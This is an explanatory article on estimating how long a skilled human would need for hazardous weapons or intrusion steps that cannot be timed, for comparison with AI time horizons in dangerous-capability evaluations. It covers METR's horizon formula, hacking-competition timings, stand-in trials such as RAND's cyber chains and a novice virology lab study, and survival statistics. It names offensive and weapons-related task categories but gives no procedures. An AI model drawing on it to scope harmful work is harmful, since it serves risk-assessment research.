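# Estimating how long hazardous tasks would take a human expert when nobody may be asked to perform them

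## Why some harmful tasks have no measured human time

Companies and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, partly to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They often state the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person would need to finish it. For ordinary software work, evaluators can measure that time by hiring a programmer and timing the work. A hazardous task is a step towards serious harm that evaluators cannot ethically or lawfully ask anyone to perform for timing, so they have to estimate how long it would take.

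Evaluators get a measured time by timing a person, called a baseliner, doing the task. An estimated duration is a judgement of how long the task would take, made without timing anyone. Both are given in minutes and hours, so they are easy to confuse.

### Human time as a unit of difficulty

Scores on different tests cannot be compared directly, and a test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using the time a task takes a human as a common unit. This put very different jobs on one scale, such as picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds), converting a data file from one format to another (56 minutes), and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-card code (8 hours). Across their tasks, the models' average success rate fell steadily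 as the logarithm of human time rose. They wanted such a scale partly because they feared that capable systems might one day develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on their own, but every task they used was harmless software, research or reasoning work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the same unit for cyber tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI defends human timings as more objective than the alternatives, but concedes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

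Evaluators use human times to derive a model's time horizon, which is the human task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, the research non-profit where Kwa and colleagues developed the method, tracks these horizons on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

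To find a horizon, METR has baseliners attempt each task and combines the times of those who succeed into one length (it takes the geometric mean, one convention among several). The model then attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. A curve fitted to all the results gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

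The fit supplies h and β separately for each model. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of β(log h − log t), and that is the sense in which they fit success against the logarithm of human time: every doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the doubling runs from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

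horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An invented model with h of 4 hours and β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 × (1/4), or one hour. On a task that takes a person 16 hours, its chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The fourfold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times.

AISI gives a good example of how to interpret a result. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the model has a fixed computing budget for each task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

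The assumption that difficulty for models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time holds only roughly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

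### Why the harmful step needs a duration of its own

To estimate from a model's horizon whether it could do a task, an assessor also needs to know how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether the invented model could carry out one step of an attack unaided. The curve gives it an 80% chance of success if a skilled person would need an hour for that step, but only 20% if they would need 16 hours. Further testing on harmless tasks won't show which case applies, because the missing number is how long a person would need for this particular step.

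The gap matters more when harm takes several steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success. If a route has several phases that must all succeed, the paper multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the phases before it. It does not take these probabilities from time horizons. An assessor who did so would need a human time for every phase, and an error in any one of them could change the overall probability substantially. For example, if three phases each have an 80% chance of success, lowering one of them to 20% reduces the overall probability from about 51% to about 13%.

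Even a perfect estimate of how long a task takes a human expert is not enough if the model's time horizon was measured on a different kind of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. An assessor who compares the length of a laboratory step with a horizon measured on programming is assuming that the model is about as good at laboratory work as at programming.

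### What stops the clock

The most obvious reason is that some of these tasks are illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid the development and production of these weapons and require member states to enforce the ban at home. Both allow protective research, but a company would struggle to claim that exception for timing a chemist to evaluate a chatbot. Computer intrusion is also a crime in most countries, though it depends on permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, for example, access is an offence only if it is unauthorised.

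Research ethics rules out some studies that the law may permit. An example is timing how long a practised recruiter needs to draw an unsuspecting stranger towards an extremist movement. In many countries much of that conversation would be lawful speech, but no ethics committee would approve the study, because the stranger has not agreed to take part and may be harmed. If the researchers asked for consent, they would be timing a different task, because a person who knows about the attempt will respond differently.

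Physical danger to the worker or the public is another reason some tasks have no measured time. A licensed laboratory may lawfully handle a lethal agent, but getting a more accurate time estimate is a poor reason to risk an accident. The usual way of timing people would increase that risk. METR's baseliners earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. That incentive is sensible for programming, but it would encourage someone handling a nerve agent to rush.

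The remaining obstacle is that a task can be unsafe to write down even when it is safe to perform, as with a purely theoretical exercise such as a design on paper. A timed task needs written instructions, starting materials and a rule for scoring the result. Kwa and colleagues also checked that every task was possible by having a person complete it at least once, and they recorded the screens and voices of baseliners on the longer tasks to prevent cheating. These are good records for a data-conversion exercise, but for a weapon, the instructions would state the problem precisely, the scoring rule would define what counts as working, and the recording of a successful run would be a tutorial. Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm.

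### Intrusion work and weapons work

These barriers affect the two kinds of work that most concern evaluators very differently. For intrusion, the main barrier is usually the law, and evaluators can stay within it by building and owning the target. A test network is also more realistic than most simulations, because it runs the same kind of software as a real one. If an attack goes wrong, the evaluator resets the machines. AISI's shorter cyber tasks work this way. Each is a self-contained exercise, such as taking apart a program or exploiting a flaw in a website, and AISI has timed experts on many of them.

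Evaluators can now stage quite elaborate intrusions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both of the OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That figure cannot be used as a human's time, but no legal or ethical barrier would stop AISI from timing a human expert on the same network.

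A sandbox mostly leaves out other people. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network and nobody responded to the attack. Help Net Security notes that it also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems found in a working company. An intruder who must hide from an alert security team presumably works more slowly. Much of intrusion can still be timed in a sandbox, but the measured time covers the technical work and not the extra time spent dealing with defenders.

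Hacking can be timed on a simulated network because it is still a network, but weapons work has no equivalent copy. A simulated pathogen is only software, so it leaves out whatever makes real laboratory work slow, such as failed cultures, contaminated samples and the skill needed to handle equipment. Using real materials brings back the legal bar and the danger, and the information hazard remains either way. People can be timed on harmless portions, such as a routine laboratory technique with legitimate uses, but not on the steps that distinguish a weapon from ordinary science.

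Attempts to quantify risk show the difference. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to cyber and biology. For cyber, they could use incident data and results from a simulated corporate network, though they stress that many of their inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any quantitative threshold. That conclusion covers every step from capability to harm, so missing human task times would be only part of the reason for it.

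### How much measurement already rests on estimates

Evaluators estimate human times instead of measuring them for many harmless tasks, especially long ones, as well as for forbidden tasks.

| Task set | Tasks with measured human times |
|---|---|
| METR, original suite (2025), all tasks | 148 of 169 |
| METR, original suite, tasks of 8 hours or more | 6 of 14 |
| METR, enlarged suite (January 2026), tasks of 8 hours or more | 5 of 31 |
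| AISI, narrow cyber suite (May 2026), all tasks | over a third |

The METR rows for long tasks come from METR (2026), published in January with the enlarged suite. METR had more than doubled the number of long tasks, and the share of them with measured times fell from 43% to 16%. AISI used expert estimates for the tasks it had not timed. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it had few human timings for them.

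Even METR's count of five may be too high. The enlarged suite includes five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR rates these at eight hours because it gave baseliners eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. If these are the same five tasks, which seems likely because the numbers match, then eight hours is the time allowed, and METR had no completion time in the ordinary sense for any of its longest tasks.

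Some harmful tasks have no measured human time for mundane reasons. As METR explained in its March note, either nobody was asked or chose to attempt the task, or nobody succeeded. The original suite took more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work. On the longer tasks, baseliners often failed more than half the time, and a failed attempt gives no completion time. When there is no measured time, a researcher estimates how long the task would take, sometimes after consulting an expert.

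As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks to find their limits. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

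When nobody has timed a long programming task, METR can pay more baseliners to attempt it and, if one finishes, find out how far off its estimate was. Nobody can check an estimate for a weapons step this way, because nobody may be asked to perform the step. Confidence in that estimate has to come from the method that produced it and from the method's record on questions whose answers are known.

Three substitutes for a measured human time are in use or feasible. An evaluator can build a stand-in task, which is a harmless version of the hazardous one, and time people on that. The evaluator can also compare the hazardous task with an analogue task, which is a different, harmless task whose duration is already known. Or the evaluator can ask specialists to estimate how long the hazardous task itself would take, using structured expert judgment, a fixed protocol for collecting and combining their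 estimates along with their uncertainty and reasons.

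## Defining whose time is being estimated, and for what

All three substitutes produce a number of hours, which means little until the assessor has decided whose hours they are. Kwa and colleagues found an example in their own code, where a program kept crashing because a folder was missing. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in 5 minutes, while a skilled contractor who had never worked on it took 81 minutes, about 16 times as long. Both fixes were good enough to use unchanged, so there are at least two correct answers to how long this repair takes a skilled person.

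An assessor needs a written task specification before anyone builds a stand-in task, picks an analogue task or questions an expert. It should state who does the work, what help they have, where the work starts and ends, and how to combine several people's times into one figure.

### The performer and the working conditions

Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with contractors on four repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. They attribute much of the gap to context, meaning knowledge of the project that experienced staff have but an outsider couldn't get from the instructions or general expertise. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One repair took a maintainer under 5 minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed it in all 30 attempts.

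Four repairs are not much evidence. A simpler reason to estimate a skilled outsider's time for comparison with METR's horizons is that METR measured those horizons against outsiders. To estimate how much time a model would save an established team, the assessor needs the insider's time instead. For weapons work, "an expert" could mean a veteran of a state programme or a good microbiologist who has only read about the step, so the assessor has to specify which.

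The definition also has to specify what help the performer gets. METR barred AI tools on most of its longer tasks but allowed them on RE-Bench. No single correction factor accounts for that difference. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower than human-only teams on average, but several times faster among elite teams.

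The definition of the end point should include a standard for how good the finished work must be. On another of the four repairs, the maintainer produced usable work in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes on a version that still needed changes to be usable. The ratio of their times, about 5.5, understates the gap because the contractor had not finished the same job.

The choice of when to start timing matters most for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of baseliners on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. For long tasks, it matters more whether the time includes overnight breaks. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of attacks on AI systems, lists a human time of 18.7 hours for one challenge. That could mean 18.7 hours of work, or it could be the total time elapsed for someone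 who worked for an evening and had a good idea the next morning.

### Averages and failed attempts

In its January note, METR estimated that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than 1.25 times. One such convention is the choice of average: an arithmetic mean in place of METR's geometric mean would raise its average times by about 25%, because a few slow people pull it up. Kwa and colleagues found that human times are roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For a lognormal distribution the median equals the geometric mean, and

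arithmetic mean = geometric mean × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. A 25% gap implies a σ of about 0.67, so about two-thirds of people would finish within a factor of two of the median, in either direction. The true spread is probably somewhat wider, since METR had only a few baseliners per task.

METR averages only the successful attempts because many baseliners failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it profitable to give up early and try something else. But leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the three successes is 2.9 hours. If the fourth person would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean for all four is at least 3.7 hours. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can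 use such censored times properly.

METR considers consistency more important than which convention is used. That is right for tracking a trend, but an estimate for a hazardous task comes from outside METR's system, so the assessor has to deliberately match it to METR's conventions. The choice of performer deserves the most care, because the wrong performer may throw the estimate off by a factor of ten, compared with 25% for the wrong average.

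### First-blood times in hacking competitions

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams break into specially built programs to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Competitors call the first successful solution "first blood". Evaluators like first-blood times because hundreds of skilled people attempt the tasks legally and at no cost to the evaluator. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used these times, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, to rate 40 competition tasks.

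A first-blood time is the fastest time in the field, so it depends on how many people entered. Suppose a typical competitor needs 10 hours and times vary as much as METR's averages imply. The fastest of 10 competitors will typically finish in a little under 4 hours, the fastest of 100 in about 2 hours, and the fastest of 1,000 in just over 1 hour, even though the task is equally hard each time. A different team may also have been fastest on each task, so a list of first-blood times may not show how quickly any one team would complete them all. *CAI* (2025), which introduces a hacking agent of the same name, has this problem too because it compares the agent with the best human on each challenge.

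Other errors make first-blood times too long. For one competition, Zhang and colleagues looked only at the eight teams that had solved every challenge. For each challenge, they took the shortest time from the start of the competition to a solution by one of these teams. If all eight teams left a challenge until the second day, its time includes the first day's work on other challenges. They also left out any team that solved a challenge faster but failed a different one.

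Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) reports that first-blood times also fell by about 16% a year across 423 practice machines released between 2017 and 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions. The fall was sharpest after language models appeared, but its cause is hard to establish. When competition timings fell in a similar way, the entrants, challenges and tools all changed at once, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Some recent times may have been set by AI, since *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes AI agents solving standard cryptography challenges at speeds implausible for people.

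Because first-blood times can err in either direction, no fixed multiplier converts them into a working professional's time. Selecting the fastest team probably matters most in a large competition. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used first-blood times as his main anchor and acknowledges that this may have lowered his horizon estimates considerably. The research firm Lyptus instead worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

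### Palisade's competition study

Competition logs can yield better figures than first-blood times. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, obtained such data from Hack The Box. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran an AI track in Cyber Apocalypse, an open competition of 62 challenges in March 2025. Of 8,129 registered human teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. Two AI teams entered four agents in total. The best, CAI, solved 20 challenges and came 859th, in the top 21% of teams that solved at least one.

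Petrov and Volkov timed human teams from when they first opened a challenge's files or started its server until they submitted the flag, which excludes the wait before a team turned to the challenge. They then fitted METR's curve to the AI results and put the 50% horizon at about one hour of effort from a median participant.

The label on their chart instead refers to the top 1% of human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports the horizon on that chart as 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes. The chart most likely uses the median time among the top 1%, or about 80 teams. If so, "median participant" greatly understates the skill of the people whose time was used.

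Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon for different percentiles of the leaderboard, and it stayed within a similar order of magnitude, which still leaves room for differences of several times. Weaker teams also have recorded times only for the challenges they solved, so their figures omit the hard challenges they failed, which should count as long times.

These times are also for teams, not individuals. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, an average of 2.3 per team, so an hour on the clock could represent more than two person-hours of work. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* raises the same concern about an earlier contest, in which some human teams were much larger than others.

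### One login challenge, three durations

One Cybench task comes from a public competition in Hong Kong. Entrants face a website that asks for a username, a password and three one-time codes. They also get the site's source files, which reveal the password and contain a flaw that makes the codes unnecessary.

The organisers announced that four teams had solved the challenge 4 hours 52 minutes after the competition opened. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the challenge had come out in a second batch, four hours in, so they recorded 52 minutes. That is a reasonable duration for the fastest teams.

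If 100 teams eventually solved the task (an invented number) and their times varied by the factor of two implied by METR's averages, the first four teams were the fastest 4%. The median successful team would then have needed about 3.2 times as long, or 2.8 hours. Dividing that time by the insider's advantage of 5 to 18 times gives 9 to 33 minutes for the programmer who wrote the login page, assuming the advantage Kwa and colleagues found in repairing code also holds for attacking it.

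The last column applies each duration to a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1.

| Performer | Duration | Model's implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer who wrote the page | 9 to 33 minutes (20 used here) | 92% |
| Fastest teams | 52 minutes | 82% |
| Typical successful team | 2.8 hours | 59% |

All three durations are defensible, but the model's actual probability of success is the same whichever one the assessor uses. The assessor should estimate the time for the kind of performer whose times were used to calculate the model's horizon. If those performers were skilled outsiders working alone, the typical team is the closest of the three, though a person working alone might take longer.

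### Describing a hazardous task without writing a recipe

A full specification of a hazardous task may itself be an information hazard. The assessor can reduce the risk by describing the result, the starting position and the working conditions while leaving out the method. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* summarises its two test attacks this way, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI adds elsewhere that the networks are small and undefended and that the attacker already has a foothold. An expert can infer a good deal about the likely duration from these details, which teach an attacker almost nothing.

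Public catalogues of attack techniques also let an assessor name the kind of step without explaining how to carry it out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses one called MITRE ATT&CK to divide attacks into steps. The description of a weapons step should give no more detail than published official summaries do. It can still state the performer's training, the general type of facility, and whether waiting for materials or results counts toward the time.

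For each further detail, the assessor can ask whether it would change an expert's estimate and whether it would help someone attempt the task. The assessor can include details that only affect the estimate. Details that do both are difficult, and they often concern the exact standard the result must meet or the problems likely to come up during the task.

Leaving those out makes the estimates less precise. In METR's eight-hour programming task, for example, the expert must make a trading simulation run 30 times faster without losing any function. Without the number, the instruction is just to make the simulation faster, which could take an afternoon or a month. Experts who read such a description will imagine different tasks, and averaging their answers will not fix this. If they write down their assumptions, an assessor can at least see whether they disagree about the task or about the time.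 The assessor can also measure the loss of precision on harmless tasks by giving some experts the full instructions and others a censored version, then comparing both sets of estimates with the measured time.

### A specification template

The entries below describe the login challenge, for an assessor who wants to compare it with a horizon measured by METR's conventions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
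| Purpose | Compare with a 50% horizon for cyber tasks, based on professionals' measured times |
| Performer | One security professional with about five years' experience, working alone |
| Prior exposure | Knows web security; has never seen this site's code or a published solution |
| Tools and help | Standard security software and web search; no AI tools and no advice from colleagues |
| Starting materials | The site's source files and the address of a running copy |
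| Working conditions | Nobody monitors or defends the site; wrong attempts carry no penalty |
| End point | The performer submits the flag from the running copy |
| Quality standard | The flag is exactly right; partial progress counts as failure |
| Clock | Working time from opening the instructions, including reading; breaks excluded |
| Time limit | 8 hours |
| Failed attempts | Left out of the average, to match the horizon; recorded separately with the time spent |
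| Summary wanted | Geometric mean of successful attempts, with the fastest and slowest times |
| Details withheld | None; for a hazardous task, list the kinds of detail left out and who may see them |
| Date | Month and year, because tools and typical skills change |

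## Timing a harmless version of the task

The specification shows which parts of a hazardous task an evaluator could lawfully ask someone to perform. A stand-in task keeps as many of those parts as possible, including the skills, equipment, order of steps and standard for success. It leaves out whatever makes the work harmful, usually a dangerous material or a victim who has not agreed to take part.

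### How the missing part affects the time

Suppose a laboratory step involves a dangerous microbe and the stand-in task uses a harmless one. Preparing equipment and recording results should take about as long with either. The dangerous microbe also requires protective clothing, slower handling and decontamination, which add time to every session. Failed attempts may account for more of the difference in time. If the harmless microbe is easier to work with, people will need fewer attempts, and the stand-in could take days less than the real step even if each attempt takes equally long.

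An evaluator can measure some of these effects by adding the missing condition to the harmless task. For example, one group of laboratory workers could handle a harmless sample at an ordinary bench while another handles the same sample under full containment rules. If the containment group takes 1.4 times as long (an invented figure), the evaluator can use that ratio to correct for containment. For intrusion, the evaluator could time people on the same test network with and without a security team watching it.

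The evaluator cannot put back the property that makes something a weapon, because that would recreate the hazard. Instead, the evaluator has to ask specialists whether that property would add work, cause more failures or make no difference. If they think it accounts for most of the difficulty, a precise time for the rest of the task is of little use.

### RAND's hacking trial

The research organisation RAND ran a large trial of stand-in tasks for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges making up a complete intrusion. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices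 to people with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them AI models from 2025.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

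The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, their times count in the AI group, while similar novices without AI failed and were left out. The true effect of AI on speed could then be larger than 2.2 times.

The group without AI matters most for estimating human time. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, so the trial mostly produced censored times for the harder chains, which show only that someone needed longer than they had. If a participant divided the eight hours between chains, the evaluator should record the hours spent on each one, because someone who spent two hours on a chain without finishing has shown only that they need more than two.

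The findings about AI went out of date within months. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running two models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour with minimal human oversight. Completion times for people working without AI should stay useful for longer, since a new model does not change how quickly they work.

### A laboratory trial with novices

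*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half could also use AI models from 2025 with safety filters switched off.

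The trial mainly tested whether people could complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect of AI in either direction. It does show that eight weeks of half-days was too little time for almost all of these novices.

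Cell growing was much easier, and 95 of the 153 participants succeeded. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting only time within the trial. Hong and colleagues do not treat this as a difference in working speed, because participants worked on several tasks at once. To measure working hours, an evaluator would have to record which task each person was doing and when.

The designers also had to change the work to keep it safe. They chose biologically unrelated materials for the different tasks, so participants never joined the steps into one continuous process. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the DNA work. The trial therefore leaves out the time needed to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory and fix problems carried over from one step to the next.

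The organisers also found it hard to predict how many people would finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the group without AI would complete the core sequence, while experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12.0%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. A pilot is especially important for timing, because a time limit that looks generous may produce hardly any completed attempts.

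Neither trial measured how long experts take, which an assessor would need to know for a comparison with METR's horizons. Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and RAND was studying attackers below expert level. An evaluator could lawfully give the same harmless laboratory tasks to experienced scientists, which would probably produce far fewer censored times.

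### Safes, a weapon design and a germ factory

Makers of safes have long used simulated burglaries. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under a standard called UL 687. Its testers attack a safe with specified tools, and the clock runs only while they are working on it. A TL-30 rating means that the safe's door resisted them for 30 minutes of net working time. The rating is a censored time, because a buyer learns only that the testers needed more than 30 minutes. The test also leaves out the alarms and guards that a burglar would have to get past.

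The Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began in May 1964, came much closer to weapons work. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, and expected this to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years, according to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967).

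Those three person-years cover much less than a weapons programme. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the rules excluded engineering, fabrication and production of the nuclear material. The time also includes writing. The main write-up took about half a person-year according to Frank's report, while Dobson and colleagues say that documentation took almost half of the total effort. Subtracting the writing leaves roughly 1.5 to 2.5 person-years for the design, although the physicists thought that writing had also improved their understanding.

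The end point was also uncertain because the laboratory let the physicists decide when they had finished. They had a complete early design by December 1965, after 19 months, but kept improving it for another year. They later wrote that they would have submitted a design at the earlier stage if they had known how long the improvements would take. An assessor could therefore record the task as taking either 19 or 31 months, depending on what counts as a finished design.

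This stand-in left out the material and the building work, but the design was real. The laboratory had to give the physicists security clearances, and the law treated their work as secret as soon as they produced it. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, released further documents on the experiment, but government reviewers had withheld most of the technical content.

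The US Defense Department later ran Project Bacchus, a physical stand-in for biological weapons production. According to International Information Programs' *DoD News Briefing* (2001), the department wanted to know how easily someone could buy the necessary materials commercially. It set up a facility in Nevada that worked only with simulants, harmless substances that resemble the germs used in weapons. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), a reporter asked whether American research on biological weapons complied with the convention banning them and was told that all the work was consistent with treaty obligations.

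The sources on Bacchus give calendar dates but no usable working time. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) dates the project to 1998–2000 and its test runs to November 1999 and August 2000. GlobalSecurity.org's *Nevada Test Site* gives a starting date of 1997 and says the main aim was to test whether sensors could detect such a facility. The first test therefore came between one and three years after the start. A military spokeswoman could not tell AlterNet how many people worked there, so an assessor cannot convert the dates into person-hours. The staff also had no particular reason to work quickly, since the project was meant to test sensors.

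### Estimating a typical time when most people fail

Suppose ten testers each have eight hours for a stand-in task. Four finish, after 3, 5, 6 and 7 hours, and the other six are still working when time runs out. The geometric mean of the four successful times is 5.0 hours. The typical time for all ten must be longer, because more than half of them needed over eight hours.

The evaluator can use the failed attempts by counting all the hours worked. The four finishers worked 21 hours between them and the other six worked 48, which makes 69 hours in total. If everyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each hour, then

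finishing rate = finishers / total hours worked = 4 / 69 = 0.058 per hour

median time = ln 2 / finishing rate = 0.693 × 69 / 4 ≈ 12 hours

A rate of 0.058 gives each tester a just under 6% chance of finishing in any given hour. The calculation assumes that this chance is the same in the first hour, when the tester is reading the instructions, as in the twentieth, when they may be close to a solution or out of ideas. The estimate of 12 hours depends on this assumption because nobody in the example worked for longer than eight hours.

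Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, found some support for a constant rate in intrusion work. They had students attack a university computer system with permission and recorded the working time between successful breaches. They proposed that attackers begin with a learning phase, in which they rarely succeed, then use standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones, which also rarely succeed. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted a constant rate. An evaluator might therefore assume a constant rate for people trying known methods, but not for beginners or for a target that requires a new idea.

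Other summaries of the same ten records give quite different answers:

| Summary | Result | Treatment of the six unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of finishers | 5.0 hours | Ignores them |
| Average time spent within the limit | 6.9 hours | Counts each as 8 hours |
| Median from a lognormal curve | About 9 hours | Assumes that all ten times follow one lognormal distribution |
| Median at a constant finishing rate | About 12 hours | Assumes the same chance of finishing in every hour |

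The lognormal estimate may be more realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that human times were roughly lognormal. But four successes are too few to tell the two curves apart. Even assuming a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about 5 to 44 hours. Recruiting more testers or extending the time limit would improve the estimate more than choosing a better formula.

The assessor should still use the 5.0 hours to compare the task with METR's horizons, because METR also averages only the successes. The estimates of 9 and 12 hours are better for judging how long a typical tester would need. Reporting the ten original records lets readers calculate either.

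Hong and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which does not assume that finishing times follow a particular curve. Each time someone finishes, the method calculates the share of people still working who did not finish at that time, then multiplies these shares together. People who leave early count until they leave. In the example, nine of the ten testers are still working after the first success, eight of those nine after the next, and so on until 60% have not finished at eight hours. The method does not extrapolate, so it shows only that the median is more than eight hours.

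Their trial also shows that assuming a constant rate can be badly misleading. The 153 participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, and nine completed the core sequence. From these figures, the formula gives a median of about 1,700 hours, or more than a year and a half at the trial's pace of 20 hours a week. But the chance of finishing was not constant. The organisers released tasks on different dates, and participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce the virus, so nobody could have finished the sequence in the first few days. It is safer to conclude that most novices like these would need more than about 150 hours.

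When nobody finishes, the evaluator can still calculate a lower limit on the median time. Suppose ten testers each work for eight hours, 80 hours in total, and all fail. If the finishing rate is constant and the median is below about 18 hours, the probability of ten failures is less than 5%. The evaluator can therefore report "probably more than 18 hours" and state the assumption of a constant rate. If the task is impossible for these testers, there is no median.

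All of these calculations also assume that people stop because time runs out. A tester who gets stuck and gives up after three hours was probably less likely to finish than those who carried on. Treating that person as an ordinary censored case makes the estimate too short, so the evaluator should record why each person stopped.

### Using a stand-in's time as a lower bound

None of the participants in these trials had to work in secret. The RAND and laboratory participants were volunteers, the Nth Country physicists worked inside a government laboratory, and the Bacchus staff worked on a secured federal site. Someone working in secret might have to avoid ordinary suppliers, move equipment or stop for weeks after a scare. Fear of arrest might make them rush or check everything twice. Asking trial participants to imagine that fear cannot reproduce it.

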